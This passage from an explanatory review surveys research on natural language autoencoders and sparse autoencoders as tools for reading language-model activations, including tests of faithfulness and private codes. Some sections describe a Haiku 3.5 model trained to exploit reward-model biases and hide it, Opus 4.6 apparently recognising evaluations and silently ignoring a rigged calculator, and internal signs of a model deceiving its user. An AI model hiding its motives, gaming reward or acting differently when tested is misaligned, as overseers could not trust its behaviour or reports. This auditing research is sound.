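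The researchers tried to avoid this problem in another experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt saying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave even numbers. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, adding the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't name the output it produced, so the effect is less likely to come from a general push towards certain words. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model would then respond to the edit even if its original state had not been a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

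### The Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". Across the five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

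Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. A model trained on these could learn to look for small signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Here the outside check is a fact that neither half of the NLA could have created. The reconstruction score could have been just as high if the explanations had named the wrong language, but the explanations would then have been a poor guide to the data. The check supports their general theme, that the model treated these users as foreign-language speakers, but not every detail of their wording. It is also unclear how much the NLA shortened the search, since Russian answers to English prompts are already a strong hint that prompts and answers had become mismatched.

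### Better reconstruction, worse answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book excerpt was written, and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen received either the text itself or only NLA explanations of activations from four to eight random places in it. With almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read the explanations than when it read the text.

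This test is harder than the five earlier tasks because giving the model the text isn't enough to solve it. But the text does contain the answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, especially on period and native language. So the NLA helped Qwen report information that a more capable model could have worked out from the text.

They also followed several abilities through 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging over four versions of the method with three runs each. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, they diverged:

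| What the explanation should reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the target has been trained to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept that the researchers added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| The age group of a blog's author | Stayed about level |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed about level |
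| The period of a book excerpt | Declined |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem | Declined |

Reconstruction kept improving throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the abilities that stopped improving may depend on information that isn't in the activations. The hint task, for example, requires the NLA to report what the model would have answered without the hint, and an activation may contain little about that. Missing information doesn't account for the abilities that declined, because the NLA had reported the relevant information earlier in training. Explanations have limited space, so training may replace a phrase about the book's period with one that helps reconstruction more.

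In another experiment, Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor that read only the last twelve tokens of the original text reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA can therefore score well by passing on recent wording, even if it describes nothing that the target has computed from it. When they gave the verbalizer the activations from twelve consecutive tokens, it quoted longer stretches of the text, with an average longest match of 11.2 tokens compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

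They also tried 50 extra training steps that rewarded the verbalizer for accurate claims and penalized it for false ones. Claude judged accuracy by comparing the explanations with the preceding text and several continuations written by the target. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became less sensitive to added concepts. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. For example, the standard NLA wrongly placed a Korean-language event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained this way described an "academic event or presentation". Even the short phase directly rewarded only checkable claims about the text, and claims about the target's internal state did not affect the reward.

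### Whose knowledge is it?

When an explanation describes an essay's author as a native Korean speaker, the activation may contain that information. But the verbalizer could also have recovered a few of the essay's words and inferred the author's native language from them, or learned to mention nationality from the warm-start summaries.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines this problem in two older methods. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, much as an oracle does, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also scored 64% when given only the input text, without activations. A verbalizer can therefore score well on these questions without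 reporting the target's knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. LIT identified a person's country 72% of the time when it matched what one would guess from the name. When they shuffled the countries among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and LIT's answers fitted the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Both methods scored zero on attributes that were themselves invented.

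They also tried the reverse, pairing a verbalizer trained on the invented facts with a target that wasn't. LIT scored 27% on average over six attributes, compared with 24% when both models were trained on the facts. Guessing explains some of the correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the score didn't fall when the target wasn't trained on the facts, so there is little reason to think the answers came from the target.

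These experiments didn't include NLAs, and other results show that a verbalizer can report information that only the target contains. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover information that was absent from the input and came from the target's fine-tuning, although the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on models that play Taboo, a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. They subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's, which should remove much of what the two share. An NLA for the original model then named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Its verbalizer could only have gotten these words from the activations.

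The concepts that Bazzani and Mossing added to Qwen's activations provide similar evidence, because the text didn't mention them. But secret words like "ship" and "moon" are already familiar to the verbalizer. It may be able to recognise a familiar concept in an activation but not a fact about an invented person. That would explain both these successes and the failures that Li and colleagues found.

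An auditing experiment at Anthropic is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors without access to the training data discovered the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained what the documents had taught.

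A comparison between layers suggests that the activation still mattered. Although both verbalizers started from the same weights, an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. An NLA built from the unaltered Haiku would be a cleaner test, because it could not add details from its own memory of the documents. Ruling out the verbalizer's memory matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what the altered model has learned, since the verbalizer inherited that memory from the model. It matters more if the auditor wants to know whether the model used this knowledge in a particular answer.

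The verbalizer can also reason from what it reads. Chalnev points out that if it can recover a maths problem from the activation, it can solve the problem while writing the explanation. Bazzani and Mossing's maths task doesn't rule this out, because the judge accepted any method plausible for the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that a verbalizer with a single activation has less to reason from than a model with the full text.

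Chalnev found a clearer case in simple arithmetic. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe recovered the first digit from the activation every time, while the explanation contained it only 52% of the time. The explanations mostly gave numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem was. Since the activation contained the digit, the wrong numbers evidently came from the verbalizer's habits.

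The influence of the summaries is the hardest to isolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt leads Claude towards a certain kind of answer and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text for the warm start, partly to give Claude fewer occasions to speculate about an assistant's thoughts. Gains during reinforcement learning are easier to credit to the activations because that stage uses no summaries, but the penalty still keeps the wording close to where it started. Lek and colleagues describe an experiment in which NLAs with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced explanations that differed in plausibility.

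## Natural language autoencoders: whether the English or a private code carries the information

The warm start and the penalty keep an NLA's explanations close to ordinary English, but ordinary words can still carry a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor relied on something a person would overlook, such as the order of the passages or a choice between two synonyms, rewriting should ruin the reconstruction. But shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow as training went on. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove content.

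Dingeto found much the same in the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. He scored reconstructions by cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The original explanations scored 0.84. Paraphrases kept 89% of that score and synonym substitutions kept 83%, but masking the content words left only 4%. Shuffling all the words left 37%, so the reconstructor seems to use whole sentences as well as keywords, though some of the drop may occur because scrambled text is unlike anything it trained on.

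These tests can rule out a code that depends on phrasing, but not one that depends on content. If a verbalizer wrote "cattle" for Texas, a paraphrase might change the word to "cows" and a French translation might change it to "bétail". A reconstructor that has learned the convention could still turn either word into the right vector. To find such a code, we have to know which claims are false and whether the reconstructor depends on them.

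### Deleting claims and flipping them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 explanations into claims and check each one against the original text. The text supported about 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

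The researchers then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. We would expect the opposite if a code in false words carried most of the information, so this is some evidence against such a code. But the differences only appear on average, and the reconstructor is too noisy for checking individual claims.

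Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness explains this order just as well as truth does. A false claim about a Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor find the region for Korean history, and true claims are on average the closest. They also note that if false claims greatly reduced the verbalizer's reward, training should have made them rarer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

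Dingeto replaced one specific detail in an explanation with a false alternative instead of deleting it, left the rest unchanged, and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. He calls a claim grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen explanations, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. For nearly all the others, the score was about the same with the original or the false detail.

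This is compatible with the deletion results, because deleting a claim removes its topic along with its details. If an explanation names a Korean king, deleting that claim removes some of the information about Korean history, while substituting another Korean king keeps it. The reconstructor can therefore depend on a claim's presence without depending on its accuracy.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because Dingeto's method recovered the topic only 28% of the time when the activation was known to encode it. The result also depends heavily on how the edits are worded. One language model he tried for writing them often changed the surrounding text too, which inflated the number of grounded claims about sevenfold. He used a different model for the final results, and 99.3% of its edits changed only the intended claim.

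Some of the missing details may not be in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for guessing, compared with about 18% for the general subject. A nonlinear probe might recover more, but no training can make a verbalizer accurately report a fact that the activation doesn't hold. Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose only because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences to suit it, and his separate audit found no more grounded claims than before.

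### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï describes a more drastic experiment in which researchers trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from a warm start of deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody knows the full truth about the activation.

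To give one NLA a false start, the experimenters asked Claude to work out what mattered in each passage and then write something related but wrong. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in medieval Portugal. After the warm start, this NLA's FVE was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal one. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap without making the text much more truthful. The share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. In the normal NLA, that share fell from 21% to 7.6%, so the standard training made its explanations less truthful as it improved reconstruction.

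The experimenters also checked whether reinforcement learning keeps whatever the warm start contains. They added the same sentence, demanding the destruction of Carthage, to every warm-start description. The verbalizer dropped it completely within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In another version, Claude used metaphors to work a love of Carthage into its warm-start descriptions. After 100 steps, 9% of the verbalizer's explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

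A constant sentence gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to rebuild, and it uses up part of a limited length, so training removes it. A false description can be useful if it varies with the passage. If the verbalizer invents Portuguese villages for passages about craft workshops and something else for recipes, the reconstructor can learn to distinguish the two. The Carthage results therefore show that training discards useless text, not that it discards false text.

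The false-start NLA may also have relied on a small part of the explanation that was true. Even in its deliberately false explanations, Claude nearly always quoted the final word of the passage correctly. An NLA explanation for Qwen usually has three paragraphs, and the last describes the final token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has almost no effect. An NLA whose warm start contained only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's result that a reconstructor could reach 0.64 from just the last twelve tokens of the original text.

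The result could come from a few true words in the explanations or from a pattern in the false ones, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. One test would be to give the false-start explanations to the normal NLA's reconstructor, which should be able to use a correctly quoted final token but not a convention that only the false-start pair had learned.

The experimenters used one small, rather old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Their normal NLA was also much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, although its FVE was higher (0.70 compared with 0.61). A larger NLA might respond differently to a false start.

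### Private codes in stories with known facts

To test whether false words carry information, Dingeto trained NLAs on template stories in which he knew every fact, the same kind he used for RECAP. Each story's activity and ending come after the point where the activation is read, so the activation can't contain them.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation has Mia at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. It nevertheless scores 0.94 for reconstruction. Flipping each claim in turn has these effects:

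| Claim in the explanation | Fact in the story | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly uses the only true claim, but it does use three false ones. The clearest example is "paint". The activation contains nothing about the later activity, so the word must carry information about something else, presumably an earlier part of the story. A person reading the explanation could not tell this.

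False but grounded wording of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of story, even though the verbalizers had started from correct descriptions. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's explanations. For the parts of the story where he had found a code, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to the new reconstructor being worse overall. The pattern also held, to within about five points, when the new reconstructor had trained on different sentence templates. As with L2X's single pixel, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor had learned a shared code that other reconstructors mostly could not decode.

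When Dingeto used RECAP to make the name, place and object easier to read from the target's activations, no codes appeared in any run. This suggests that codes develop partly because the facts are hard for the verbalizer to extract. But the stories have a tiny vocabulary and rigid templates, which may make it unusually easy to reassign a word such as "mirror". On ordinary text with Pythia-160M, 48% of the words an NLA stated were grounded and only 6% were true. This resembles a code, but words merely related to the truth could produce the same gap.

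### Why no reconstruction score can rule out a code

Denamganaï's proof extends the swap of "Texas" and "cattle" to any change of convention. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement, so that σ⁻¹ can undo it. Now change both halves of the NLA:

- The new verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever V would write z.
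- The new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ to the text before it applies R.

The new reconstruction, R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))), equals R(z), so even a very high FVE can't rule out a private code. If σ reassigns texts at random, a person reading σ(z) learns no more than they would from an explanation of an unrelated activation.

The proof covers scores for the verbalizer's own explanations. Paraphrase tests and a change of reconstructor can still be useful, because they depend on how the NLA treats text from outside the pair. The proof also doesn't rule out that, among NLAs people actually train, those with higher FVE tend to be more informative. The training penalty can also distinguish between conventions, because it depends on the verbalizer's wording. But it favours the wording of the warm start, which the false-start experiment shows can be false.

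### Recognising a conversation but not its details

Since reconstruction can't measure what a reader learns, Denamganaï tested readers directly. He used Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on real conversations between people and chatbots, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, its style and what the user and assistant did. It also wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A reader given the NLA's explanation had to pick the true account.

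The basic score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But a true account may stand out for reasons unrelated to the explanation, for example because all its rivals contain an awkward edit. Denamganaï therefore gave each reader an explanation from a different conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

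For Qwen, a language model reading the explanations scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. This was 0.052 of a possible 0.437 gain, or about 12%. The same model achieved 99.7% of the possible gain when it read the conversation itself, so the task was solvable.

Reconstructors can also serve as readers. They turn the explanation and each account into vectors, then choose the account whose vector is most similar to the explanation's. The table gives the results for Qwen. The second column shows the basic score, with accounts of other conversations as the false choices. The last two columns show the gain against close rivals, first with the true account in its original words and then with a paraphrase.

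| Reader and evidence | Finding the right conversation | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, explanation | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, explanation | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, explanation | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

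The explanations are usually good enough to recognise a conversation, but they help little in choosing between two similar accounts of it. After the explanations were paraphrased, only the language model still showed a statistically significant gain from them. Its gain for Gemma was about 25%, which is better but still far below what the conversation provides.

Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, so comparing the two reconstructor rows tests for a private code. With the original wording, Gemma's reconstructor did better by 0.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 7.4-point advantage for Gemma's reconstructor to a 6.8-point advantage for Qwen's, so a small private code is still possible, but it couldn't account for most of what is missing.

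The reverse swap did hurt performance when the true account kept its original wording. On Gemma's explanations, Qwen's reconstructor gained 12.2 points less than Gemma's own, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some conventions. After paraphrasing, however, Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The evidence for a private code is therefore weaker in Gemma than in Dingeto's stories.

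The test is hard because the accounts can concern any part of a conversation, while the NLA reads the activation from a single token near its end. The probe's small gain after paraphrasing suggests that many details are absent from that activation, or at least hard to extract. The near-perfect result from the conversation itself is partly due to how the test was constructed, because another language model had already removed rival accounts that it couldn't reject using the same text.

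A second experiment avoids some of these problems by focusing on the model's own processing. Denamganaï gave the two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and only a separate run without the hint can distinguish them.

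A linear probe on the activation distinguished the two cases fairly well, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma (0.5 is chance). But none of the 465 Qwen explanations or 630 Gemma explanations mentioned a hint, and readers with the explanations gained at most 8%. At least at the one token position that Denamganaï tested, the activation contained useful information that the verbalizer left out.

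### Identifying a state and describing it

Even an explanation with no private code can contain claims that the reconstruction score doesn't test. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second describes what it does. If the first part gives the reconstructor enough to find the right vector, we could delete the second, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without hurting the reconstruction.

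In practice, the second part may change the reconstruction a little, but the verbalizer then gets credit for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not the claim is true. The deletion experiments can't settle whether claims about the model's processing are accurate either, because they deleted only claims about the input text.

Anthropic's best reply is that its researchers checked several descriptions by intervention, for example by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" or "reward" to "penalty". Šekrst and Geld accept that the reconstructor turned the edited words into directions that affect the target model. They deny that this confirms the original description, because a word can produce the right direction and still misdescribe that direction's role. The intervention tests the description, and the reconstruction score adds nothing to that test.

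In a stricter version of the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation, instead of adding a difference vector to it. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The Opus failure may mean that the researchers used the wrong layer, or that the explanation didn't capture enough of the plan.

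In another case, a more independent check supported the NLA explanations. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph, which doesn't use the NLA, also showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 before the tool call, and this feature outweighed the one for 92.

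Such a check is much harder to find for some claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took explanations at 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the share of flagged transcripts in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic tended to lower it.

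These results show that the explanations respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. That could be a belief about being tested, but Šekrst and Geld object that it could also be a response to artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark. The same manipulations would probably change all three. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where only some of them are present, such as a real user making a very artificial request.

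Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and describing parts of NLAs separately, and having auditors treat a description as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention. One easy test is to edit the description and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives no support to that part of the text. If it does, researchers can predict the effect of the edit, add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activation, and check the prediction. The prediction would have to come from the ordinary meaning of the edited words. Otherwise, a private code could pass because the reconstructor has learned to turn its words into effective vectors.

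### Different repairs for codes and for gist

The experiments so far point to two separate problems. In Dingeto's stories, false words carry precise information that only the trained reconstructor can decode. In the released Qwen NLA, the explanations mostly convey a loose gist, though another reconstructor can decode them about as well. Gemma seems to have the second problem and some of the first.

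An independent reconstructor can expose a private code. Training the verbalizer against several reconstructors might discourage such codes, since any convention would have to work with all of them, but nobody has shown that this works for a large NLA. It would also do little about explanations that give only a loose gist, because an outside reconstructor can use "Korean history" just as well as the original one can. To get more specific explanations, training has to reward finer distinctions, and the activation has to contain them. If the activation lacks them, researchers need another layer or token, or a change to the target such as RECAP.

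Lek and colleagues tried to reward finer distinctions. They started with the standard NLAs they had retrained for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. In these NLAs, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Two quantities that both rise during training will usually correlate, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

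They also identified a kind of information that the standard reward can't detect. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still choose one vector. If it chooses right, the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for "horizontal".

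Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The verbalizer's reward adds up the reconstructor's performance over many levels of noise, from almost clean copies to almost pure noise. The results were:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
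|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The explanations also had fewer writing faults and were about as useful for identifying properties of the text. They were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for Gemma.

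This is a real improvement, but its cause is unclear. The four-direction example explains why Flow-NLA might reward more informative text, but not why that text should be more truthful. A false claim can narrow down the possible activations as effectively as a true one if the reconstructor has learned when the verbalizer tends to make it. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models make the cause harder to isolate.

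## Explained variance against human legibility: the arguments

Flow-NLA changed what an explainer is rewarded for, but researchers still disagree about how much reconstruction should count. If one explainer has an FVE of 0.8 and another has 0.6 but much clearer labels, some would choose the first, some the second, and some would say that neither score should decide it. Plain SAEs are a good test of these positions because they are simple and researchers have run several controls on them.

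### Rudin's objection to a second model

The most sweeping position is that nobody should explain an opaque model with another model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for it in areas such as bail, parole and medicine. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.
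2. It can't reproduce all of it, because then we could keep the explanation and throw the black box away.
3. So the explanation is wrong on some inputs, and we usually don't know which ones.
4. If we can't tell whether an explanation is right in a particular case, we can't trust it, and it gives us no reason to trust the black box either.

An explainer that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten, and a defendant can't know whether theirs is one of those cases.

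Rudin would object even if the explainer agreed more closely with the model, because two models can make the same predictions from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model that can't fit a curved effect of age could use race to make up part of the difference, in which case the dependence on race would come from the explainer.

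Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. A list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In her work on power failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data.

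Rudin's remedy of using inherently interpretable models works best for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are too complicated for such models, and cites the argument that doctors should use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. For language, the closest equivalent is probably OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which their developers don't expect to match frontier models.

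Readable models may need explaining too. *No silver bullet* points out that an explanation read off such a model by hand can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. For example, a decision tree might approve a loan if the applicant has savings or a job, and check savings first. For an applicant with a job but no savings, the path through the tree is "no savings, has a job, approve", although the job alone is enough. An algorithm can find and remove such conditions efficiently. We don't need to understand the algorithm to check its answer, because we can change the savings and see whether the decision changes.

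That is a good reply to the fourth step of Rudin's argument, since an opaque process can produce a short explanation that people check for themselves. For example, NLA explanations led Anthropic's researchers to mismatched training examples, and the researchers could search the training data without trusting the verbalizer.

The second step is also weaker than it seems, because scientists learn about people from mice even though a surrogate always differs from what it stands in for. Šekrst and Geld compare a transcoder-based replacement model with a model organism, though more as a warning than a defence. Inferences from a surrogate to its target depend on a similarity that researchers often question but seldom test, and biologists took a century to spell out the reasoning behind them. But interpretability researchers can check a replacement model's results in the target model, as in the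 Dallas experiment, just as biologists can check results from mice in people. Rudin's argument therefore doesn't rule out every second model.

A newer objection is that the second model may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B with better tools, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

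Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs are offshoots of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He admits that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Neuron labels also need the same tests as latent labels. But if his estimate holds up, part of the credit problem disappears, because nobody doubts that the neurons belong to the target.

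### What the unexplained part might contain

Proponents of putting fidelity first have in mind an auditor who doesn't know in advance what to look for. A clear explanation of 80% of an activation may omit the one thing that auditor needs to find. Researchers can improve a bad label later, but only if the explainer has kept the information to be labeled.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a language model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits can require SAEs at several layers, which lowers performance further. He thought many people missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale, even though a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE that captured only half of the features,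 or a tenth of them, might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

FVE can be even less sensitive to rare features. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 5 to one activation in 10,000. Leaving it out adds 25/10,000 = 0.0025 to the average squared error. If the total variance is 100, FVE falls by only 0.000025, even if the feature is the only internal sign that the model is deceiving its user.

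The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues fits this worry, since the features their SAEs missed were mostly the rare ones. But in an easier version where all 3,200 features were equally common, only TopK did well, recovering 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK closely matched just three. Rarity therefore can't be the only reason SAEs miss features, and an SAE can have a respectable FVE without finding even the common ones.

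The main objection to putting fidelity first is that squared error weights directions by size rather than importance. Deshpande studied this using readouts, linear probes fitted separately to the original activations and to the reconstructions. He proved that two reconstructions can have the same squared error, number of active latents and average effect on readouts, while each preserves a readout that the other distorts. For example, one direction might encode whether a text is in French and another, with the same variance, whether it is sarcastic. An SAE that loses the French direction has the same FVE as one that loses the sarcasm direction, but the difference matters to an auditor looking for sarcasm.

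Deshpande also compared the cost of dropping a direction under the two measures, in a simplified setting where the explainer just keeps a limited number of directions. For a direction with variance s, the costs are proportional to

squared error: s

readouts: (s / (s + r))²

where r is the strength of the penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. With r = 1, a direction with variance 100 costs 100 under squared error and 0.98 for readouts. A direction with variance 1 costs 1 and 0.25. So the stronger direction matters 100 times as much under squared error, but only about four times as much for readouts.

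The stronger direction still comes first if every readout counts equally. An SAE will keep the weaker one instead only if someone chooses to give it about four times the weight. When Deshpande declared a group of weak features important in simulated data, the median distortion of their readouts fell by 25%, with no visible increase in squared error.

Information can survive compression without becoming easier for the network or a person to use. On GPT-2 small he declared nothing in advance, and his method reduced average distortion by about 11% at matched squared error. Roughly two-thirds of random readouts clearly improved, while about a tenth got clearly worse. But with reconstructions from the same SAEs, GPT-2 was slightly worse at choosing the right name to finish a sentence, presumably because its later layers can't be refitted to the reconstructions as a probe can. In a separate test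 on a Pythia model, concepts were no easier to read from five latents than with a standard SAE.

Some researchers measure fidelity by the target's predictions instead. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper limit on a language model's expected loss that passes through an SAE. Apart from allowances for sample size, the limit is the sum of:

- the model's loss with the SAE inserted, using only a fixed pool of latents
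- the average change in loss due to reconstruction
- the share of inputs that need latents outside the pool, multiplied by the width of the range of possible losses

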